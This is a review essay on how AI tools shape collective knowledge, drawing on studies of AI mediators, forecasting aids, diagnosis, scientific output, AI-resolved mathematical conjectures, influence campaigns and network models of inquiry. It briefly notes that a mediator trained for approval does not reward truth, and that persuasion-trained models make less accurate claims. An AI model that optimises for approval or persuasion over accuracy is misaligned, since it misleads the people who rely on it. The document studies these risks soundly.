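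People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups that used the AI were less divided afterwards, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not. Successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's.

This mediator is a real example of an aggregator, but its developers trained it to maximise approval, and that training does not reward true statements over false ones. If five people all wrongly doubted that a treatment worked, they would most readily endorse a statement that expressed their doubt. Approval may be the right aim for a question about values, such as whether to lower the voting age, but it is a poor aim for a factual question unless the group's errors happen to cancel out.

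Forecasts can be checked for accuracy once the outcome is known. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six events. Some could consult a language model instructed to reason like an expert forecaster, and others one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. Both groups were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than people with a weaker assistant that gave no forecasts.

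The researchers also checked whether sharing an assistant made people's forecasts so similar that the crowd became less accurate, and found no consistent sign of it. This is some evidence against the monoculture argument, but six questions are too few to settle it. A shared error that affected one question in twenty could easily be missing from the sample, and one of the six questions had an unusually large effect on the results.

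In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with lists from five language models, using 2,133 written medical cases with known diagnoses. Mixed groups diagnosed the cases more accurately than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. Doctors and models tended to make different kinds of error, so when the models missed the right diagnosis, a doctor had often listed it.

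The doctors and models in this study never communicated; a formula merged their lists. The result therefore shows how much a mixed group knows collectively, but a group that talked might use that knowledge less well. Doctors who read the models' answers first might repeat the models' mistakes, which would remove the independence that made the combination accurate. A hospital could avoid this by asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

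### Individual output and the range of science

Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But their research covers a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics, and engagement between scientists is 22 per cent lower. These findings come from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, in which Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers, using a language model to identify the ones that relied on AI. The University of Chicago summarises the main results in *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

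The engagement measure is based on whether papers that cite the same work also cite one another. When they don't, a field begins to look like Bala and Goyal's Royal Family, in which everyone watches the same few people and a mistake by those few can spread to everyone else. But a lack of mutual citation can also just mean that a tool is useful to many people who have no reason to read one another, such as astronomers and geologists who use the same image classifier.

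We can't tell from these figures what AI caused, because scientists choose whether to use it. If people who already published six papers a year took up AI, and people who published two did not, AI users would publish three times as many papers even if AI had changed nothing. Access to money, data and large teams could also lead to both AI use and more citations. AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers in those areas would adopt it first, and papers that use AI would cover fewer topics even if nobody had changed subject.

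The classifier also makes mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged papers that really use AI with the share of AI papers it finds, was .875. If both shares were .875, one flagged paper in eight would be a mistake. Random mistakes would make the real differences look smaller. The classifier also misses chatbot help that the scientists don't mention, and much of the AI in these papers is older machine learning, so the results may not apply to research advice from a chatbot.

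Even if the narrowing is real, it may not make science less accurate. In the simulation of shared research advice, communities found better strategies under the same conditions in which they lost diversity. Counts of papers and citations don't measure accuracy either, because a popular mistake can produce many of both.

AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to have broadened research. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins that already had a known structure. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second. Because the comparison follows proteins instead of scientists, it is less vulnerable to differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. However, interest in neglected proteins might have grown without AlphaFold.

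Hill and Stein also found that scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently using the predictions to help with experiments. The supply of new evidence therefore did not noticeably fall, contrary to what the knowledge-collapse model would suggest. These findings may differ from Hao and colleagues' result because a tool that needs plenty of existing data attracts people to well-studied topics, while one that supplies missing data makes neglected topics easier to study.

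### Mathematical beliefs that turned out to be false

In the autumn of 2026, AI overturned several beliefs that experts had held for decades. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The task is to decide whether the variables can be given values that satisfy every condition. Trying every combination of values takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

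OpenAI announced a refutation in October. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a factor that matters less, the running time is:

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually falls below any fixed c as n grows, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If the unknown constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, which saves nothing, and still .75 for 2^64 variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless there are at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Experts were wrong about what is possible in principle, but this algorithm gives no reason to stop expecting large 3-SAT puzzles to remain hard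 in practice.

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier in which he called the hypothesis "widely believed". The two main reasons he gave were that many people had looked for a faster method without finding one and that he believed it himself. He made similar remarks about two other problems, finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. AI found slightly faster methods for both.

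A failed search is good evidence that something doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it if it did. A hundred researchers who all try variations on the same techniques may provide little more evidence than ten. Someone who is sure that no faster method exists also has little reason to spend years looking for one, like an inquirer in the bandit model who has given up on B.

AI made such searches much cheaper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October released full or partial solutions to 372 of them. Each took roughly three hours of ordinary computing. More than nine in ten attempts failed, a rate that would discourage a doctoral student but had no effect on the model. OpenAI was exploring deliberately and paid for the failed attempts.

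The correct exponent of matrix multiplication was another surprise. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications by the obvious method. The exponent is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that decades of work had lowered the best known value to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2, which is the lowest possible value because the result alone has n² entries.

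OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and several mathematicians then proved the same bound in their own ways. In November the model proved that no method can do better. For a table with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, n^2.371 is about 3 billion steps, n^2.25 is 1 billion, and n² would have been 100 million. Human researchers had been lowering the exponent, but many of them were wrong about how low it could go.

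AI also confirmed some existing beliefs. Gasarch notes that the unique games conjecture, another favourite assumption, turned out to be true. The Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians expected to be true, was proved in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count of resolved problems measures how fast questions are being settled, but it doesn't show how often experts had been wrong, since they may have expected a counterexample or been surprised by a proof.

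### Why a checked proof needs so little trust

A proof can be right even if its author is biased. Many of these results come with a version written for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean would reject a faulty proof from a company that wanted the Exponential Time Hypothesis to be false. Readers therefore don't need a record of the company's past honesty. In Holman and Bruner's drug model, doctors had to build up such a record slowly from noisy reports.

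Selective reporting does little harm for a related reason. If a drug company runs 4,000 small trials and publishes the 372 most favourable, readers who don't know about the others will badly misjudge the drug. But if an AI attempts 4,000 problems and solves one, the failures don't affect whether its proof is valid, and matter only for judging the AI. Someone who saw just the 372 successes might think the AI could solve almost anything, when it fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it received.

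Lean confirms that a formal statement is true, but people still have to confirm that it means what they intended. Gasarch raises this concern in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Szeider examined the formal statement for 3-SAT and found it correct, with a slightly weaker running time that still refutes the hypothesis. The formal version of the matrix result leaves out division, which the written version allows, but Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that this does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. Reading a short statement is far easier than checking the 111 pages of argument behind it.

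Only 42 per cent of the October results had a complete Lean certificate when Leech and colleagues wrote about them. Maier reports that in the same month, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no formal version after a sign error was discovered. So even in mathematics, how much readers need to trust an AI depends on whether it has supplied a certificate.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that checking is not enough. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the limited attention this requires. The danger resembles the one in Hahn and colleagues' simulations, where irrelevant items delay relevant ones.

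The response to the 3-SAT result suggests that researchers can keep up when a result is important enough. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and by late November there was an elementary one, described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). It may take years for anyone to simplify the proofs of less famous theorems. DeMillo and Lipton's argument is strongest as a point about understanding, because a certificate can correct the belief that a statement is false without explaining why it is true.

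The refutation also shows why people still need to understand how results depend on one another. Researchers had proved many statements of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard". Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard, although the old argument no longer shows it. A community that concluded from the refutation that they were all easy would replace one false belief with several others.

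Most empirical questions have no equivalent of Lean. A program can check that a trial's conclusion follows from its data, but it can't verify whether the patients existed, whether the instrument worked, or whether the company hid nine other trials. The arithmetic in Palmer's ulcer study would have passed such a check. Forecasts with a deadline and code that must pass tests come closer, because the outcome doesn't depend on who made the forecast or wrote the code. For a new drug, the nearest substitute is a large registered trial, which may take years.

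### Influence campaigns and persuasion

People who want to mislead others can choose questions that nobody can check quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know its purpose. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The campaign's AI-written social media comments appeared to draw little attention.

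Access to institutions that already had an audience seems to be what worked. An AI can write a thousand comments in minutes, but they compete with everything else on the site, and readers have no reason to trust an unknown account. Readers have more reason to trust an article in a real outlet because of the outlet's reputation. The article may also enter the material that AI systems search, and in the experiment described earlier, a fairly small share of one-sided documents was enough to tilt an AI's answers.

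OpenAI can report only the campaigns it noticed among its own users, so its account is a selected sample. The evidence it gives of the campaigns' reach, such as an official denial or a published article, also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how the people's views changed. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the conversation to the person mattered less. The most effective methods worked largely by getting the model to give more information, and where they made it more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

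The same kind of conversation can correct a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect remained two months later. Whether AI makes a group more accurate therefore depends on more than how persuasive it is.

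The weak response to the Iranian comments doesn't contradict these experiments, because the two measure different things. Participants in the experiments had agreed to have a conversation and read the replies, while most people scroll past a stranger's comment. If a conversation moves someone by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only one in a thousand people who see a comment starts a conversation, the average effect on those who see it is a hundredth of a point. A chatbot that people already consult has their attention, so the failure of the comments is little reassurance about what a biased chatbot could do.

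## How far do the model results survive changes in their assumptions?

Researchers have not tested most of the models' predictions in real communities, so it matters how much those predictions depend on the modellers' choices. Modellers can test this dependence by changing a model's numbers, such as the size of the group, or its structure, for example by letting people exchange opinions instead of data. Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with what people do. A result can pass one of these tests and fail another.

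### Changing the numbers

Rosenstock and colleagues varied the parameters of the bandit model and found that the Zollman effect disappears when the better option is easy to recognise. *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) varied group size and connectivity separately. In its model, groups of 3 to 96 people chose between an option that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 49 per cent of the time, without knowing either rate. Each person ran one trial per round.

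The right amount of communication depends on how much time a group has. After 2,000 rounds, groups of up to eight did best with as few links as possible, but groups of 12 or more did best with about 35 per cent of the possible links. After 10,000 rounds, groups of up to 12 did best with few links, and larger groups did best with about 20 per cent. Large groups with few links did badly partly because news of the better option had not yet reached everyone.

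Networks with similar average accuracy differed in how much their results varied between runs. In a group of 48, about 80 per cent of people on average favoured the better option, both with very few links and with 78 per cent of the possible links. With few links, the share was close to 80 per cent in most runs, but with many links, everyone was right in about three quarters of the runs and everyone was wrong in the rest.

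That risk of total failure was lower in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, where a complete network of 100 people found the better option in 99 per cent of runs, even though the difference between the two options' success rates was only a tenth as large. But each of those people ran a thousand trials per round. With one trial each, a group of 48 has only 48 results when its members first revise their beliefs, so early bad luck can still mislead everyone. The two simulations also represent beliefs differently, but the amount of early data probably explains much of the difference in their results.

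A large community can also protect itself by working in teams. In a model of 96 people in teams of 12 to 24, with tight links inside each team, accuracy was highest when the modellers redirected about a tenth of the links at random, which loosely connected the teams. An AI that relayed every result to everyone would remove that partial separation.

*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) examined how connectivity, community size, the strength of initial beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties between members affect whether a group agrees too early. Cutting links was only one way to make a group more accurate. The gains in accuracy often required a lot of resources, which the percentage of successful runs does not show.

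### Evidence, arguments or bare opinions

Changing what people send one another can reverse the advice a model seems to give. Assaad's *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* compares several forms of communication in one simulation. Ten agents try to decide whether a claim is true, and each gets one new result per round for 100 rounds. Depending on the version, they keep their results to themselves, pass them on, average their credences with their neighbours', or report only whether they believe the claim. Listeners treat each such report as another result. All the versions use the same results, which keep arriving whatever the agents believe.

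When agents read the evidence correctly, passing on results worked best, averaging came next, and both did better than no communication. Yes-or-no reports did worst and were the only method that led whole groups to agree on the false answer. An agent with eight neighbours who all reject a true claim hears eight negative reports per round but gets only one result of its own, so the reports outweigh the evidence.

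The ranking changed when agents misread the evidence. If 55 per cent of results favour the truth, an agent that reads them correctly raises its log-odds for the truth by about .02 per result on average. Assaad shifted each agent's reading of every result by a fixed amount, which varied between agents from −.1 to .1. The 40 per cent of agents with a shift below −.02 drift towards certainty in the falsehood, and they do so faster when they receive more results. On hard questions, passing on results was therefore worse than no communication, and averaging was best.

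Averaging improves scores on Assaad's accuracy measure partly by making mistaken agents less certain. Suppose 60 per cent of agents would become sure of the truth on their own and 40 per cent would become sure of the falsehood. If they give half their weight to the group's average, their credences in the truth end up at about .80 and .30. Accuracy, measured as one minus the squared error, rises from .60 to .78, but the same 40 per cent still think the falsehood is more likely.

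People in real discussions also give reasons. In *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023), agents exchange distinct pieces of evidence. When they disagree about whether a patient has lung cancer, for example, they can cite the patient's smoking habit or X-ray. They recognise arguments they have already heard and do not count them twice.

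Suppose two doctors start at even odds that a patient has cancer. One learns that the patient smokes, which multiplies the odds by 3, and the other sees a suspicious X-ray, which independently multiplies them by 4. Their credences are now .75 and .80. Averaging would put both at about .78, but exchanging their reasons would put both at odds of 12 to 1, or about .92. If a third doctor then mentioned the same X-ray, their credences would stay at .92.

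A group can become more extreme through discussion even if everyone reasons well, as happened in simulations by Assaad and colleagues. The available facts could include three arguments for the claim and three equally strong ones against it, but in any one run they usually favoured one side. Members' first opinions tended to lean the same way, and discussion gave them more of the arguments they had been missing. So a group that becomes more confident after consulting an AI has not necessarily been misled.

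The result also depends on which arguments people pass on. Under one of the framework's rules, each agent shares the argument that best supports its current position, so supporters of a claim never mention the arguments against it, even if they all know some. The framework's first version also assumes that everyone agrees on what each argument implies, so disagreement can come only from missing information. That assumption is more realistic for a medical test than for a political dispute.

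### Rival theories, conformity and changing links

Sharing an opinion can be useful if it shows how strongly someone favours each theory. In another simulation by Hallgren and colleagues, 24 agents first see evidence for the phlogiston theory, and then the evidence changes to favour the oxygen theory. Four agents see the change clearly, while the other 20 get only weak signs of it. When agents share how strongly they favour each theory, the 20 become nearly certain of the oxygen theory. When they share only what each theory predicts, the 20 do not become nearly certain before the simulation ends, and they change their minds more slowly than they do with no communication.

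The agents treat messages differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the poor performance of yes-or-no reports. Hallgren and colleagues' agents share a degree of support and move 2 per cent of the way towards the group's average in each round, while Assaad's agents count every repeated "yes" as new evidence.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude that network models of science need pluralist agents, which can weigh rival theories against each other. That conclusion applies more to averaging models, where each person has a single estimate, than to the bandit model, whose inquirers already weigh two hypotheses about option B. The simulation supplies both theories in advance, so it can't show whether pluralist agents would be better at inventing new ones.

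The bandit model assumes that people use the option they believe is better. In the model from *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, they also want to do what their neighbours do:

score for A = expected success rate of A + k × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B)

The score for B is calculated the same way. Suppose k is .1 and someone expects B to succeed 55 per cent of the time and A 50 per cent. If six neighbours use A and three use B, A scores .80 and B scores .25. She uses A, so the group does not get the data she would have produced about B.

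In random networks of ten people, groups settled on using the better option in 96 per cent of runs when k, the level of conformity, was .0005, but in only 55 per cent when k was .1. The shape of the network also mattered much more at the higher level, where the cycle succeeded in 87 per cent of runs and the wheel in 57 per cent. The wheel did worse because everyone put pressure on the person at its hub. Networks of two close-knit groups joined by a single link often split permanently, which does not happen in the ordinary model.

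Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, prove that groups under pressure to conform eventually reach the truth. People in their model state opinions instead of sharing data, and they get new evidence regardless of the opinions they state. Listeners allow for each speaker's wish to fit in. They learn a lot from someone who contradicts all her neighbours, since only a person with strong evidence and a strong commitment to the truth would do so. The proof requires that such people can exist and that evidence can be arbitrarily strong.

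Over 100 turns, however, conformity slowed learning in Mohseni and Williams's simulations. The ring network did best, and the star network, in which everyone is linked only to one central person, did worst. So both models support the claim that conformity does harm in the short run. Whether the harm is permanent depends on whether people still get evidence about an option that nobody uses.

Most models also keep the links between people fixed. Michalski and colleagues built a changing network from phone calls and text messages among about 180 students, with links that lapsed after three days without contact. Even on the easiest question, members of this network took nearly 1,500 rounds to agree, much longer than in the fixed networks. On harder questions, they all agreed on the truth less often than in most of the fixed networks. The failures came mainly from small groups that had lost touch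 with the rest, so most people could be right even when not everyone agreed.

Changing links delay agreement, but they also bring evidence to people who would not get it in a fixed network. When Michalski and colleagues used the students' links from a single day and kept them fixed, agreement became highly unlikely, because isolated groups could never hear from anyone else.

### Comparing the models with people

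Experiments don't consistently support the claim that limited communication can help people search for solutions. Zollman counts work by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, and by Mason and Watts, among the studies that support it. Jonard and colleagues, however, see some support in the study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, although the effect seems to depend on the task, and they call Mason and Watts's findings inconclusive.

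In another experiment, by Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, connections encouraged people to gather more varied information but could also discourage them from exploring different solutions. So the value of communication depends on whether a group lacks information or varied solutions. These experiments mostly resemble the landscape models, so they are only indirect evidence for the Zollman effect in a choice between two uncertain options.

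Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson tested groups whose members made estimates and then learned about one another's. In one of their experiments, groups connected in a small-world network made smaller individual and collective errors than groups connected in a complete network. This result contradicts the averaging model, which predicts that complete networks will be among the most accurate. It doesn't confirm the bandit model's explanation either, since nobody in the experiment could give up testing an option. Perhaps people who heard fewer opinions kept more of their own independent judgement.

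A model can also predict a group's behaviour correctly for partly the wrong reasons. In an information cascade, people announce their opinions one after another, and each person sees the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. Suppose each person privately draws three marbles from a bag and says which colour they think is more common in it. If three people have said "red" and the next person draws two blue marbles and one red, that person has good reason to say "red" too. Later people may do the same, so the group can settle on the wrong colour even if all the draws together point to the right one.

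Experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way. But some people trust their own draw more than the theory recommends, which gives useful information to everyone after them. People also buy private draws more often than it recommends. This is a small reason to doubt that people will stop investigating as soon as an AI makes it less worthwhile, though buying a cheap draw in a laboratory is very different from doing years of research.

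### What such models can show

Philosophers disagree about how much a model shows when nobody has tested it on people. According to Assaad, the generally accepted view is that such models show only how something could happen. That is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that honest communication can never make a group less accurate. Zollman's simulation is a counterexample to that claim even if no real field resembles it.

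Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner defend the stronger "how-potentially" reading of their propaganda model. Because the tobacco industry did share studies selectively, the model gives good reason to look for the same process in other cases, which a purely imaginary mechanism would not.

The philosophers Frey and Šešelja want modellers to test whether their results are robust, and to base their assumptions on evidence, before using the results to explain real science. Their best argument is that small changes to a model can produce very different results. In Assaad's simulation, someone who studied only yes-or-no reports would advise scientists to communicate less, while someone who studied only data sharing among agents that read evidence correctly would advise more communication, and neither could discover the problem by running the same model more often.

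Frey and Šešelja's standard seems right for advice that would be burdensome to follow. A university that kept its researchers apart because of the Zollman effect would certainly delay their work and might gain nothing. A plausible mechanism is enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort. For example, an AI developer can check whether its system leaves out unfavourable trials without first having proof that selective sharing has misled doctors.

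*Conformity in Scientific Networks* treats the general harm from conformity as robust, because the harm appears in almost every setting and in a different model by Mohseni and Williams. It presents lasting polarization only as a possibility, because that result depends on the shape of the network.

### Replacing a model agent with an AI

An AI can break assumptions that are more reasonable for people, such as the assumption that inquirers make independent errors. Suppose ten laboratories each run 100 trials of B. Each laboratory's estimate typically misses by about 5 percentage points, but their average misses by only about 1.6. If they all analyse their data with the same AI, and it adds a shared error of typically about 3 points, their average misses by about 3.4 points. With a thousand laboratories, the average would still miss by about 3 points.

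If B succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the shared error follows a normal distribution, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the error makes B look worse than A to every laboratory. Adding laboratories or using a sparse network would not reduce this chance, because every laboratory would have the same error.

Bayesian updating is another doubtful assumption. The language models in earlier experiments sometimes combined probabilities much as a learning rule predicts, but sometimes accepted or rejected a claim because of its wording. In Assaad's simulation with 55 per cent of results favouring the truth, even a slight distortion of −.03 per result would eventually make an agent certain of the falsehood. Averaging helped there because the agents misread the evidence in different directions. Copies of one AI would tend to misread it in the same direction, so averaging their answers would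 preserve the mistake.

Most of the models also assume that a participant's habits stay the same, whereas developers regularly replace their systems. Detecting a bias of 3 percentage points takes roughly a thousand comparable outcomes. A hospital that records 200 a month would need about five months. If the developer released a new version every three months, the hospital would switch versions before it had enough outcomes to detect the bias. Testing each version on the same set of old cases would be faster, provided the AI had not learned the answers in training.

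Users often can't see the evidence behind an AI's answer. Inquirers in the bandit model know how many trials each report covers, and they use that number to decide how far to change their beliefs. A user who reads only "B is better" can't judge this. An AI that gave the number of successes and trials would be more like an experimenter in the model, although the user would still have to trust that the numbers were real and complete.

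Hallgren and colleagues raise a related concern about language models that summarise what different theories predict without recording which theory the evidence favours. A good answer to a disputed question would therefore need to state the rival theories, the evidence for each, and how strongly that evidence favours one of them. It is not yet known how well current language models can do this.

The table lists the main model results, the assumption that each depends on most, and what happens without it.

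| Result | Assumption | Without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Less connected groups reach the truth more often | The question is hard, the group is small and nobody explores deliberately | The advantage disappears on easy questions, large groups do best with a moderate number of links, and steady exploration makes it unnecessary to limit communication |
| Large groups of honest inquirers are almost always right | Errors are independent, and the group gathers plenty of data before anyone can give up | A shared AI error limits accuracy, and a small early sample can mislead everyone |
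| Uniform AI advice can harm groups working on tightly connected problems | The AI ignores the rest of each team's strategy | Advice that fits the team's strategy usually helps |
| No choice of training weights makes a fast-updating AI reliably helpful | Groups may rely on the AI to different degrees, and nobody gets new evidence | The AI helps if reliance is equal and the weights match the groups' sizes, and new evidence can correct the group unless people count repeated opinions as new |
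| Very accurate AI advice can reduce shared knowledge | Only people produce new evidence, and they do less when it benefits them less | Even a little sound evidence from the AI keeps shared knowledge from disappearing |
| A biased source keeps a group from settling on the truth | Listeners take its reports at face value | Listeners who learn whom to trust can correct a large bias but often miss a small one |
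| Genuine but selected results mislead listeners | Listeners treat the selection as a fair sample | Listeners who know how many studies exist can correct for the selection |
| Distrust divides a group permanently | People ignore anyone whose beliefs are far enough from their own | The camps eventually merge, but this may take extremely long |
| Sharing raw evidence works better than averaging opinions | People read the evidence correctly | Averaging does better on hard questions if people make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same one |
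| Pressure to conform can keep a group at the wrong answer permanently | People learn about an option only when someone uses it | The group can eventually reach the truth if evidence keeps arriving and listeners allow for conformity |
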